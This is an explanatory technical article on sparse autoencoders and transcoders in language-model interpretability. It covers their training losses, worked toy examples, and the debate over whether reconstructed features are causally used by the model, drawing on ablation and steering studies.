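# Sparse autoencoders, transcoders and the causal relevance of their features

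## How sparse autoencoders and transcoders work

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders are small neural networks that researchers train to help understand what a large language model computes. Both are tools of mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how a neural network arrives at its outputs by examining its internal numbers. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes the list of numbers that a language model produces at one point and rewrites it as a sum of a few learned components, called features. A transcoder instead takes the input to one part of the model and predicts that part's output, also through a few learned features. People can often say what a feature represents, such as text in Arabic script or surnames, but they can rarely do this for the raw numbers. Whether the language model itself relies on those features when it produces text is a separate and disputed question, and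 the dispute starts from how the two tools are built.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which carries information from earlier tokens to the current one, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token's vector on its own.

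Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to what is already there. The following equations, simplified from Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda's *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), describe one layer for one token:

x_mid = x_pre + (sum of the attention heads' outputs)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Because every part only adds to it, the residual stream at any depth is the token's starting vector plus the outputs of all the parts before that point. After the last layer the model converts it into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, and from these into probabilities for the next token. (Some models, including the Pythia family that appears in much of this research, run attention and the MLP in parallel on the same vector. The additive structure is the same.)

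The MLP first multiplies the incoming vector by a matrix to produce a wider vector. It then applies a nonlinear function to each entry, often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. A second matrix maps the result back to the width of the residual stream. The entries of the wider vector are the MLP's neurons.

The word "activation" can mean either the whole vector a model computes at some point in the network for a given token, or a single number that gives the strength of one neuron or feature on that token.

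### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

The obvious way to study an MLP is to collect the texts on which each neuron is most active and look for what they have in common. This works for some neurons, but many others are polysemantic, meaning that they are active on several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. We can infer very little about the input from the fact that this neuron is active.

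The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that the network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction in activation space, a combination of neurons, rather than its own neuron. A space of d dimensions holds only d mutually perpendicular directions, so the extra ones must overlap, and overlapping features interfere with each other. When one is active, a measurement along another's direction picks up part of it. Superposition therefore works well only if features are sparse, so that few are active on any one token and most of the possible interference never occurs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, concludes that rare features are the natural candidates for superposition, while frequent ones may need directions with less overlap.

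A team at Anthropic demonstrated the effect in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). They trained small ReLU networks on synthetic data and varied how often its features occurred. One network had two dimensions for five features. When the features were sparse, the networks stored more features than they had dimensions. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) summarizes superposition by ordering four quantities, each much smaller than the next: the number of features active at once, the number of neurons, the total number of features, and the number of possible patterns of active features.

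Superposition does not account for every polysemantic neuron. Bricken and colleagues trained models with activations so sparse that superposition was impossible, and individual neurons were still polysemantic. They explain this with an example in which one neuron is either on or off, and four equally common, mutually exclusive features, A, B, C and D, each determine a different next token. If the neuron is on for A alone, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise guesses among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron is on for both A and B, which makes it polysemantic, the model always guesses between two tokens, for a lower loss of ln 2, about 0.69. This persuaded the team to stop trying to build language models with monosemantic neurons and to decompose trained models instead.

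These methods also assume that features are directions, with strength measured along them. This is often a good description, but there are exceptions. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chen and Olah report a neuron in a heavily constrained one-layer model that was weakly active on personal pronouns and strongly active on the "m" of "diplomacy". The model made suitable predictions in both cases, so one direction represented two unrelated meanings at different strengths. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* also notes that some interpretable features have a more complicated geometry than a single line.

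### The sparse autoencoder

If activations are sums of a few directions from a large unknown set, one can try to recover that set, which is a long-standing problem called sparse dictionary learning. The dictionary that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely has 4,096 features for an MLP with 512 neurons, so one has to infer 4,096 feature strengths from 512 numbers. There are infinitely many solutions because there are more unknowns than equations. Requiring nearly all of the strengths to be zero narrows them down.

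Bricken and colleagues tried several classical algorithms for this problem but settled on the SAE, a cruder method, partly because it can handle billions of examples. They were also concerned that a sufficiently powerful algorithm might extract features from the activations that the language model can't extract itself. An SAE has nearly the same architecture as an MLP layer, so it should be about as good as the model at picking features out of superposition. This is a sensible precaution, but it shows only that the model could read a feature the SAE finds, not that it does.

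Dunefsky and colleagues illustrate the intended result with the sentence "Sally threw the ball to me". An SAE might split the activation on "me" into a "personal pronoun" feature, an "indirect object" feature and a "playing sports" feature. (The example is hypothetical, and nobody supplies the labels in training.) The SAE does this in two steps:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

SAE(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

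Here x is the model's activation, a vector of d numbers, and z holds the activations of the features, which usually number far more than d. Row i of the matrix W_enc is the encoder vector of feature i. The encoder takes the dot product of this vector with x, which measures how far x points in that direction, and adds a bias, an adjustable constant. ReLU then sets the result to zero if it is negative. Column i of W_dec is the decoder vector of feature i, the direction that the feature adds to the output when it is active. The decoder multiplies each decoder vector by its feature's activation, sums the results and adds its own bias. The set of learned features is called a dictionary.

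Training adjusts both matrices and both biases to make the following loss small:

L(x) = ‖x − SAE(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared difference between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is the sparsity penalty, which is the sum of the feature activations multiplied by a constant λ that researchers choose. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. The penalty uses the sum as a smooth substitute for the number of active features, which changes only in whole steps and so provides no useful gradient for training. However, the SAE could halve the penalty without changing its output by halving every feature activation and doubling every decoder vector. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) prevent this in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* by fixing the length of each decoder vector.

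The language model stays frozen while the SAE is trained, as *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) describes. Researchers run a large body of text through the model, collect its activations and train the SAE on them. The loss is computed only from x and the SAE, so it does not depend on what the language model later does with x.

A toy example in two dimensions shows how an SAE turns an activation into features and then into a reconstruction. Suppose the SAE has three features, A, B and C, with decoder vectors (1, 0), (−0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, −0.8), each of length 1. Its encoder vectors are the same as its decoder vectors, its biases are zero, and λ is 0.1.

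| | Only B present, at strength 2 | A present at strength 2 and B at strength 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Activation x | (−1.2, 1.6) | (1.4, 0.8) |
| Dot products with A, B, C | −1.2, 2.0, −0.56 | 1.4, −0.2, −1.48 |
| Feature activations z, after ReLU | 0, 2.0, 0 | 1.4, 0, 0 |
| Reconstruction | (−1.2, 1.6) | (1.4, 0) |
| Squared error | 0 | 0.64 |
| Sparsity penalty | 0.2 | 0.14 |
| Loss | 0.2 | 0.78 |

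When only B is present, the reconstruction is perfect even though three features share two dimensions, because the interference on A and C is negative and ReLU removes it. When A and B are both present, their overlap pushes B's dot product below zero. The SAE misses B and underestimates A. The dictionary still does well on average as long as such pairs are rare.

The penalty also pushes activations a little below their correct values during training. In the left-hand case of the example, lowering B's activation from 2.0 to 1.95 adds 0.0025 to the squared error but reduces the penalty by 0.005, so the loss falls. Two later designs, both described in *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), avoid this by deciding which features are active separately from estimating how strong they are. A TopK SAE keeps the K largest entries of z and sets the rest to zero, so it uses at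 most K features on every token. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each feature, zeroes anything below it and leaves anything above it unchanged. Its loss penalises the number of active features directly, which requires an approximate gradient for training.

Researchers can train an SAE on the activations at any point in the model. Cunningham and colleagues worked mainly on the residual stream, and Bricken and colleagues used the neurons inside the MLP. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs at three places in each layer of two of Google's Gemma 2 models: the outputs of the attention heads, the output of the MLP and the residual stream after the MLP. Dunefsky and colleagues also trained SAEs on the MLP's input, to compare them with transcoders. The location affects how to interpret the results, because an SAE on the MLP's output describes what one MLP contributed, while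 an SAE on the residual stream describes everything accumulated up to that point.

Sparse autoencoders were used on images before they were used on language models. *Position* (2025), a paper on using SAEs to discover unknown concepts, traces them to work by Coates and Ng in 2011 and by Makhzani and Frey in 2014, where the features were things like edges in images. Their use on language models took off in the autumn of 2023 with two papers a few weeks apart. Cunningham and colleagues studied Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, small open models with 70 and 410 million parameters. They used a single matrix for both encoder and decoder, reasoning that the same direction should both detect and define a feature. Bricken and colleagues, at Anthropic, used separate matrices and studied a transformer with only one layer, but at much greater length, training on 8 billion activations and building dictionaries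 of 512 to 131,072 features.

Less than a year later, *Gemma Scope* included more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million features in total. Training them took more than a fifth of the computing power used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model.

### The transcoder

An SAE lists the features present at one point in the model, but it does not describe how the model computes the features at the next point from them. Even with SAEs on both an MLP's input and its output, relating the two sets of features still requires analyzing the MLP itself, where each feature typically involves a great many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity.

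A transcoder stands in for the MLP itself. In the same notation as before, with x now specifically the MLP's input:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

L(x) = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

A transcoder uses the same equations for z and for the output as an SAE. Only the target in the loss differs: it is the MLP's output instead of the input vector. In effect, a transcoder is an MLP with a much wider middle layer and very few units active at a time, which researchers train to imitate a narrower, less sparse MLP.

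Suppose the activation (−1.2, 1.6) from the earlier example is an MLP's input, and the MLP's output for it is (1.0, 1.2). A transcoder feature with the encoder vector (−0.6, 0.8) has an activation of 2.0, as feature B did. If its decoder vector is (0.5, 0.5), the transcoder's output is (1.0, 1.0) and the squared error is 0.04. The feature detects one direction in the input and adds a different one to the output, so there is no reason here to use the same matrix for encoding and decoding, as Cunningham and colleagues did in their SAEs.

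| Dictionary | What it reads | What it has to produce |
|---|---|---|
| SAE on MLP inputs | x | x |
| SAE on MLP outputs | MLP(x) | MLP(x) |
| Transcoder | x | MLP(x) |

An SAE on MLP outputs and a transcoder are both trained to produce the MLP's output. The SAE reconstructs that output from the output itself, so the original MLP must run first. The transcoder predicts it from the MLP's input, so once trained it can replace the MLP. This makes the transcoder a model of the MLP's computation, but it may compute similar outputs in a different way, because the loss compares only outputs.

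Dunefsky and colleagues credit two proposals that predate the name "transcoder". Li, Marks and Mueller included "MLP stretchers" in a software library for dictionary learning in 2023, and Templeton and others described "predicting future activations" in a short note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* of January 2024. The note describes three variants. One predicts the MLP's neuron activations after the nonlinearity from those before it, another predicts the MLP's output from the residual stream before the MLP, and a third does the equivalent for attention. Templeton and colleagues found interpretable features with both MLP variants but could not say whether they were better or worse than SAE features. They saw an advantage in tracing circuits, the chains of features through which a model produces a particular output, because a transcoder's features connect directly to the residual stream at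 both ends.

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda then fully developed the second variant, training transcoders for GPT2-small, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B. These models were small even in 2024. Researchers have since applied transcoders to larger models. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) use them on Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Some newer transcoders add a direct linear path from input to output, or let one feature contribute to the outputs of several layers.

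### Measures and interventions

Researchers have a few partial measures of how good a dictionary is, but no agreed test. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single number to guide their work and found none satisfactory, and Lieberum and colleagues reported in 2024 that the field still had no consensus.

**L0** is the average number of features active on a token. Lower means sparser.

**Reconstruction error** is the part of the target that the dictionary fails to reproduce, usually measured as an average squared difference. To compare layers, Lieberum and colleagues divide it by the error from always predicting the average activation. The result is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and 1 for one that is no better than predicting the average.

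**Substitution loss** is the rise in the language model's prediction loss when the dictionary's output replaces the original activation. Researchers run the model on ordinary text and record how well it predicts each next token, then make the replacement and let the rest of the model run on it. A transcoder's output replaces that of the whole MLP. For comparison, Dunefsky and colleagues add a worst case, in which the MLP's output is always its average over the dataset. Substitution losses from different places in a model are not comparable. Lieberum and colleagues found similar relative reconstruction errors at all three of their sites but a consistently higher substitution loss for the residual stream. They conjecture that this is because all communication between earlier and later layers passes through the residual stream, whereas a single MLP's output is a small part of the total, so even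 a large error in it has a limited effect.

The **automated interpretability score** measures how well a written description of a single feature predicts its activations. Cunningham and colleagues use a procedure that Bills and others developed in 2023. A language model reads samples of text on which the feature is active and writes a description of the feature. Using only that description, it then predicts how active the feature will be on other samples. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. Among the first five features in one of the Pythia dictionaries, "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55 and "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11. As Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge, the procedure does not check what the feature does to the model's output, so a feature could score perfectly and have no effect on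 it.

Researchers study a feature's effects by intervening on the model. In an **ablation**, they remove one feature's contribution and see what changes. Bricken and colleagues run a text through the model up to the MLP, compute the feature activations, subtract the chosen feature across the whole text and let the model continue. The subtraction changes x to x − z_i d_i, where d_i is the feature's decoder vector. This form of the edit leaves the reconstruction error in place. In the right-hand column of the toy example, ablating A turns (1.4, 0.8) into (0, 0.8), which is exactly the part the dictionary missed. An ablation can therefore remove a concept's entire contribution to the reconstruction while some of the concept remains in the error.

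Cunningham and colleagues use a variant called patching. They record the feature activations on a second text that differs in one respect, such as a name, and add the difference to the original activation:

x′ = x + Σ (z̄_i − z_i) d_i

Here z̄_i is feature i's activation on the second text, and the sum covers only the features under test. If changing a few features brings the model's predictions close to those for the second text, the edited directions carry the information that distinguishes the two texts.

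**Steering** adds or amplifies a feature. Bricken and colleagues hold a feature at its highest observed value while the model generates text. Hanna and Ameisen multiply transcoder features by five to steer and set them to zero to ablate. They also repeat both interventions with all other features frozen at their original values, which separates a feature's direct effect on the output from its effects through later features.

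## Why accurate reconstruction does not show that the model uses a feature

Ablation and steering test different claims about a feature, and neither test settles whether the model uses that feature when it processes ordinary text. People who call a feature "causally relevant" could mean any of four things:

- Removing the feature changes the model's output.
- Adding or amplifying the feature changes the model's output.
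- Later layers read the feature on ordinary inputs, so that some of the values they compute depend on its strength.
- The feature is a unit of the computation that produced the activation. In other words, an earlier part of the model computed it as one piece, separately from everything else.

None of these follows from a low reconstruction error, and they don't follow from each other either.

### How the four claims come apart

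Suppose two neurons write values u and v into the residual stream, and both values are 1 in French text and 0 elsewhere. A later layer adds them, and the model continues in French if the total is above 0.5. Removing u from a French text lowers the total from 2 to 1 without changing the output. The ablation alone therefore makes u look irrelevant, even though the later layer reads it on every token and setting u to 1 in an English text would make the model continue in French.

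Suppose a neuron writes a value w that stays between 0 and 2 on ordinary text, and the only later neuron connected to it computes ReLU(w − 5). The later neuron always outputs zero on such text, so removing w does nothing. But if a researcher multiplies w by five, as Hanna and Ameisen do when they steer, w can reach 10 and the later neuron becomes active. Steering then reveals a real connection that the model never uses on ordinary text. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, warn of a related illusion with patching. Changing the activation along a few chosen directions can alter the model's behaviour exactly as intended, but the effect may come through a pathway the model does not ordinarily use.

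A feature can also affect the model's output without being a unit of its computation. Suppose one neuron writes an object's colour along one direction, another writes its shape along a different direction, and later layers read the two separately. No part of the model computes "red square" as one thing, but an SAE might still learn a single feature for red squares. Ablating that feature on a red square removes both colour and shape, which changes the output. Later layers also depend on the feature, because its decoder vector overlaps with both directions they read.

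The reverse is possible as well: a neuron might compute something and write it along a direction that no later layer reads.

| Invented case | Removal changes output | Addition changes output | Later layers read it on ordinary inputs | Unit of the computation that produced it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u, which has a spare copy | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| w, which never reaches its threshold | No | Yes | No | Yes |
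| "Red square" | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A value written where nothing reads it | No | No | No | Yes |

Some published definitions don't fit neatly into one column. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) calls a feature functionally important if it is important for explaining the network's behaviour on its training distribution. This definition excludes w, which does nothing on ordinary text. "Red square" probably qualifies, and u is hard to classify.

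The last column also rests on the assumption that such units exist. In the discussion under *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, a LessWrong essay, its author spells out this assumption as the claim that a feature is a direction with a specific function in the model, and that any mechanism can usefully be broken down into such directions. If some mechanisms can't be broken down this way, no dictionary will contain their units, however well researchers train it.

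### The argument from the training loss

The case against inferring use from reconstruction has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An SAE's loss depends only on the activations and on the SAE's own features and reconstructions.
2. Squared error gives more weight to directions along which the activations vary more, whatever later layers do with those directions.
3. Activations can vary a lot along directions that no later layer reads, and only a little along directions that the output depends on.
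4. Therefore an SAE can reach a low loss with features that the model never uses, while missing features that it does use.

That the loss depends only on activations is simply how the standard method works. (Braun and colleagues, among others, train SAEs on their downstream effects instead.) The claim about squared error is easiest to check with numbers. Take a model whose activations at some point are

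x = 3a e₁ + 0.3b e₂

where e₁ and e₂ are perpendicular directions of length 1, and a and b are independent and each equal to 1 on half of all tokens and 0 on the rest. Later layers read only e₂. Suppose they use it to choose between two next tokens, one that always follows when b is 1 and one that always follows when b is 0, so that the original model predicts perfectly.

A quantity that is c half the time and 0 otherwise has a variance of c²/4, so the variance is 2.25 along e₁ and 0.0225 along e₂. If the dictionary has room for only one feature, squared error is lowest when that feature represents a and the decoder bias supplies the average value along e₂.

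| | Dictionary with only a | Dictionary with only b |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | (3a, 0.15) | (1.5, 0.3b) |
| Average squared error | 0.0225 | 2.25 |
| Variance explained | 99% | 1% |
| Value that later layers read | always 0.15 | 0.3b, as in the original |
| Substitution loss | at least ln 2, about 0.69 | 0 |

A dictionary can explain 99% of the variance in a model's activations and lose everything the model uses, while another that explains only 1% keeps all of it. The size of an activation along a direction is a poor guide to its effect on the output because the later layers' weights matter just as much, and they can multiply a component of size 0.3 by a hundred and one of size 3 by zero.

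A dictionary with room for both features might learn both, but the sparsity penalty also discourages learning b. A second feature that reproduced b exactly would reduce the squared error by 0.0225 on average and add 0.15λ to the penalty, so it would lower the loss only if λ were below 0.15. The same calculation for a gives a limit of 1.5.

Real dictionaries also have too little capacity to represent every feature. Braun and colleagues point out that squared error would do no harm if activations contained a small, finite set of features, because the SAE would find them all. In practice, a larger dictionary often splits a feature into several more specific ones, so the added entries may not represent anything new. In GPT-2 small, they found that an ordinary SAE had separate features for the word "by" in phrases such as "led by", "stop by" and "posted by". Their SAE trained on downstream effects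 had features that were active on "by" or "from" across a wide range of contexts. They offer this only as a possible sign that the ordinary SAE splits features more, and they compared only one small region of the dictionaries.

Braun and colleagues report a direction in GPT-2 small that resembles e₁ in the toy case. Activations before layer 10 vary more along it than along any other direction. When the researchers replaced the activation's component along this direction with one from another text, at every position after the first token, the model's output distribution barely changed. The KL divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are, was 0.01, the lowest among the 30 highest-variance directions. The ordinary SAE nevertheless reproduced this component accurately, and 593 of its features formed a cluster pointing partly away from the direction. The match with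 the toy case is imperfect because the direction ranks first due to huge values on the first token of each text, which the experiment did not change.

There is also evidence of the opposite error, where something the model computes takes up little variance. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes a small network that learned to output both an easy feature (a copy of one input) and a hard one (whether the sum of four inputs is odd) with perfect accuracy. One of the researchers later commented on a discussion forum that activations can be strongly biased towards easy features, so interpretations based on activations may miss important features the model computes.

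That comment responded to Chughtai and Bushnaq (2025), who argue in *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* that methods such as SAEs tend to find "features of the activations", which help explain the activations' statistical structure, rather than "features of the model", which the model's own computations use. They imagine a model that takes in two numbers. In the data, the pairs of numbers always fall on a complicated curve, but the model treats the two as unrelated. Anyone studying the activations could find the curve and think it meaningful. Text contains far more such relationships than a finite model could learn to use, and since activations are transformations of text, many of the unused ones will remain in them.

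The red square example also comes from their essay. Suppose each object is red or blue and either a square or a circle. A dictionary with a feature for each of the four combinations needs one active feature per object, whereas a dictionary with separate colour and shape features needs two. Sparsity therefore favours the combinations, even when later layers use colour and shape independently. Sparsity can also favour separate features. If three features are active at once in each of two groups, covering every pair takes nine active features, while keeping the groups separate takes six. They make the same point in the comments, and add that the sparser description still need not be the one the model uses.

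The most technical example is an MLP that uses ten neurons to approximate x². Only one combination of the neurons matters, the one that the MLP's second matrix turns into the output. The other nine dimensions are by-products of the approximation. An SAE trained on the neurons has no information about which combination matters, and will probably find others. A commenter who tried the example noted that the right direction can be recovered from gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each neuron. But gradients contain the downstream information that an SAE's loss lacks.

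*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a model's activations from the mechanisms that its weights and nonlinearities implement. Activations pass through these mechanisms, so a list of directions in activation space does not show what the model does with them. Working that out can take a lot of labour and computing power.

They also point to a finding that the features depend on the text used to train the SAE. SAEs trained on ordinary pretraining text generally lack good features for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chat-formatted text have them. Because the model is the same in both cases, this is some evidence against the idea that SAEs find a model's fundamental units. I would not give it too much weight, since the pretraining text may contain too few refusals for an SAE to learn from.

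### Replies to the argument

Several people who replied to the essay accepted its examples but not its title. One said that a layer's activations are a very good place to start because the model itself constructs them and they contain all the information it needs to make its prediction. Training shapes activations, so much of the information in them may well be there because the model uses it.

This explains why b is in x, but it doesn't follow that the model needs everything else in x, or that a dictionary of limited size will keep the part it needs. There is also some reason to doubt that interpretable features come from training. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that automated interpretability scores do not separate SAE features found in trained transformers from those found in random ones. A transformer with random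 weights has learned nothing, so if an SAE finds describable features in it, their meaning must come from the text or the architecture.

In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) train one SAE on an MLP's input and another on its output, adding a penalty that encourages each output feature to depend on only a few input features. They measure this dependence with the Jacobian, the matrix of how much each output feature changes when each input feature changes slightly. The Jacobian was much sparser for trained models than for the same models with randomized weights. They call this finding preliminary. If it holds, trained models differ from randomized ones partly in the connections between features, which an ordinary SAE's loss does not measure.

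Another commenter suggested sorting features after the fact, by intervening on each one and checking whether the output changes as expected. Chughtai and Bushnaq agree that this gives some evidence of whether a feature is causal, but object that it can't distinguish one of the model's own features from a nearby direction. The test also can't detect features that the dictionary missed. In the worked case, ablating a would correctly show that it is irrelevant, but nobody could ablate b, because the dictionary has no feature for it.

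Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, offers a different defence. He argues that when researchers model a representation, the features are just a basis, a set of directions for describing the activations. If each feature has a single meaning and together they explain the activations, they are a valid account of what the activations contain. The model's computation may be hard to follow in that basis, "but you won't be misled". A comment under Chughtai and Bushnaq's essay similarly argues that, in the case of the red square, the SAE has found the right underlying features and only breaks them down differently from the model.

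The authors replied that the same defence would work for raw neurons, which describe the activations with no reconstruction error and can be combined to give every feature of the model. If validity were enough, nobody would need an SAE. The commenter answered that people can understand SAE features, if all goes well, but not neurons, and that this is very valuable even when the features don't match the model's own units. The commenter added that the downstream effects of "red square" and "red circle" taken together should match the effect of "red", so the dictionary translates the model's concepts without misrepresenting them.

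Olah's defence seems right about unused features. A dictionary that contains both a and b is a valid description of x, and including a is misleading only if someone claims that the model uses it. The defence doesn't cover missed features, because a dictionary with only a leaves out b and so is not a basis for x. The 99% figure doesn't show that b is the direction the model uses.

Chughtai and Bushnaq concede that their argument is not conclusive, which is why the title includes "may be". The examples show that activations can be reconstructed accurately using features that the model does not use. Only experiments can settle how often this happens in a large language model.

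### What changing the target can fix

If the loss lacks information about how the model works, we can add some by training a transcoder. A transcoder learns to predict an MLP's output from its input, which limits how its features can arise.

Suppose that x in the worked case is the output of an MLP, and that a is 1 exactly when the MLP's input has one of two properties, p and q, but not both. An SAE on the MLP's output needs only one feature for a, because its encoder can read a directly from x along e₁. A transcoder has to compute a from p and q. A single transcoder feature applies one ReLU to a weighted sum of its inputs, so it cannot be active when exactly one of the properties is present and zero otherwise. The transcoder therefore needs two features, such as "p without q" and "q without p". Unlike the SAE's feature, these amount to a hypothesis about how the MLP computes its output from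 its input.

The transcoder's loss still does not measure any effect on later layers. Its target is the same x, with the same variances. If the transcoder could learn a feature that computes a or one that computes b, but not both, it would learn the first, explain 99% of the variance and drop b, as the SAE did. Of the four claims, a transcoder can provide evidence about whether a feature is a unit of the computation that produced the activation, but it does not test whether later layers use the result.

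Accurate reconstruction also does not rule out features that merely reflect the data. One commenter imagined an MLP that only rotates its two-dimensional input, with inputs that fall on a curve. A transcoder could learn a feature for each segment of the curve and output the rotated segment, even though the MLP applies the same rotation to every point. Chughtai and Bushnaq agreed, and they regard transcoders as a step in the right direction but doubt that the basic version of any public technique handles all of their examples.

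Predicting a computation also brings a risk of its own. Olah calls it a failure of mechanistic faithfulness, which is the property that a replacement computes its output in the same way as the original. Different sorting algorithms produce the same sorted list, and in the same way a transcoder might match an MLP's outputs by another method. The example with p and q allows for this. The two transcoder features compute

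ReLU(p − q) + ReLU(q − p)

but the MLP might instead compute

ReLU(p + q) − 2 ReLU(p + q − 1)

Both formulas give 1 when exactly one property is present and 0 when both or neither are. But if p and q were both 0.5, the transcoder's formula would give 0 and the MLP's would give 1. The replacement could therefore match the MLP perfectly on the training data and still be wrong on unusual inputs, which are often the ones people most want to understand. Sparsity makes this problem worse because it favors the transcoder's formula, which never has more than one active term, over the MLP's, which has two when both properties are present.

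Olah notes that the methods can diverge only so far, because each transcoder has to match the model's true values after a single nonlinear step. Similarly, two sorting algorithms that had to agree on the contents of memory after every operation would probably be the same algorithm. The two formulas above differ within one such step, so this limit does not rule out such differences, and Olah built a toy model in which a transcoder learns the wrong mechanism. He separates this concern, faithfulness, from simplicity, which is whether a dictionary describes the right mechanism in the cleanest way. A lack of simplicity makes a model harder to understand but does not make the explanation false, as a lack of faithfulness does.

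Dunefsky and colleagues say they developed transcoders mainly for a different reason, which was to find connections through an MLP that hold across inputs. In their example, a researcher finds that, on one text, a feature for Polish surnames before the MLP helps activate some feature after it. The researcher still doesn't know whether English surnames would activate the later feature too, or whether Polish surnames sometimes fail to. With SAEs on either side of the MLP, researchers have to measure the strength of the connection again for each input. This would be a problem even if the model used every SAE feature.

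Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, give a reason for using transcoders that is closer to the argument from the training loss. They object that SAEs learn features for compressing activations instead of modelling what a component of the network does. This objection needs different evidence from the argument of Dunefsky and colleagues, who need to show that connections between transcoder features hold from one text to the next. Paulo and colleagues would have to show that transcoder features correspond better to what the MLP does, and neither a lower reconstruction error nor a higher interpretability score is enough to establish that.

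## What happens when single features are removed or amplified

Removing or amplifying a feature gives evidence of how it affects the model's output, which the dictionary's training loss does not provide. In most published experiments, changing a single feature changes the output. But removing one feature usually has a small effect, and the size of that effect depends partly on how the SAE was trained, so it does not reflect the language model alone.

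### Removing a feature but not the error

Anyone who removes a feature has to decide what to do with the reconstruction error. The table shows three ways to remove feature A from the toy activation (1.4, 0.8), which the SAE reconstructed as (1.4, 0) using A alone.

| Treatment of the error | Baseline | After removing A | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept in both runs | (1.4, 0.8) | (0, 0.8) | A |
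| Left out of both runs | (1.4, 0) | (0, 0) | A |
| Dropped together with A | (1.4, 0.8) | (0, 0) | A and everything the SAE missed |

The last option mixes the feature's effect with that of a bad reconstruction. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, keep the reconstruction error in both runs. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, leave it out of both when they remove a single feature and keep it when they remove several together.

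Keeping the reconstruction error and leaving it out are both defensible, but they can give different results. Suppose a later neuron adds the two coordinates, subtracts 1.5 and applies ReLU. With the error kept, removing A lowers the neuron's activation from 0.7 to 0. With the error left out, the activation is 0 both before and after, so removing A appears to have no effect.

Steering avoids this choice because it needs no reconstruction. Researchers add a multiple of the feature's decoder vector to the activation, and that multiple can fall outside the range the feature reaches on ordinary text.

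### Early steering results

The first demonstrations of feature steering used small or old models. Bricken and colleagues steered features in their one-layer transformer in 2023, and Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) did the same in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model at the time.

*Activation Steering with SAEs*, by Conmy and Nanda at Google DeepMind, compared SAE features with an existing steering method on GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019. The existing method subtracted the model's activation on "Calm" from its activation on "Anger" and added the difference while the model continued "I think you're". The strongest SAE feature at the end of "Anger" was recognisably about anger and made up 16% of the total feature activation there. Adding this feature alone produced angry vocabulary more often than adding the difference did, for the same damage to the model's predictions on ordinary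 text.

The researchers had less success with a steering vector for weddings. It broke down into many interpretable features, such as one for "wedding(s)" and one for plurals, but a vector built from hand-picked interpretable features worked much worse than the original. Also subtracting features that were active on the opposite prompt, "I do not talk about weddings constantly", improved the hand-built vector a lot, though they did not know why. Removing two features for blank spaces from the original vector improved that one too.

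Conmy and Nanda took these results as tentative evidence that SAEs find variables the model uses, and not only clusters in the data. The anger result shows that the direction can make the model produce angry text. However, the sample completions they printed used just over 30 times the feature's strength on the original prompt, so they show little about what the feature does at its usual strength.

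### Deleting features that stand for one word

Ablating a feature when it is active at its ordinary strength is a better test of how the model ordinarily uses it, provided that researchers know what effect to expect. Cho and colleagues chose single-token features because the expected effect of ablating them is obvious. Each is active on one vocabulary item and its close variants, such as "triangle", "triangles" and "triangular". If the model uses the feature to represent that word, deleting the feature should lower the word's logit.

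The analysis covered 3.9 million features from six models: GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B, Gemma-3-1B, Llama-3.1-8B and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model. The SAEs came from three families, which differ in who trained them and how: Gemma Scope and a similar set for GPT-2 small; LlamaScope; and a community set of BatchTopK SAEs, which share a limited number of active features across a batch of tokens.

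The 3.9 million figure refers to the catalogue, not the number of ablations. Single-token features are rare. GPT-2 small had 364 among nearly 295,000 features, and 91% of the 364 were in its first layer. For the ablations, Cho and colleagues selected features whose decoder vector points much more towards one token's embedding (the vector the model starts with for that token) than towards any other's. This gave at most 328 features in any layer.

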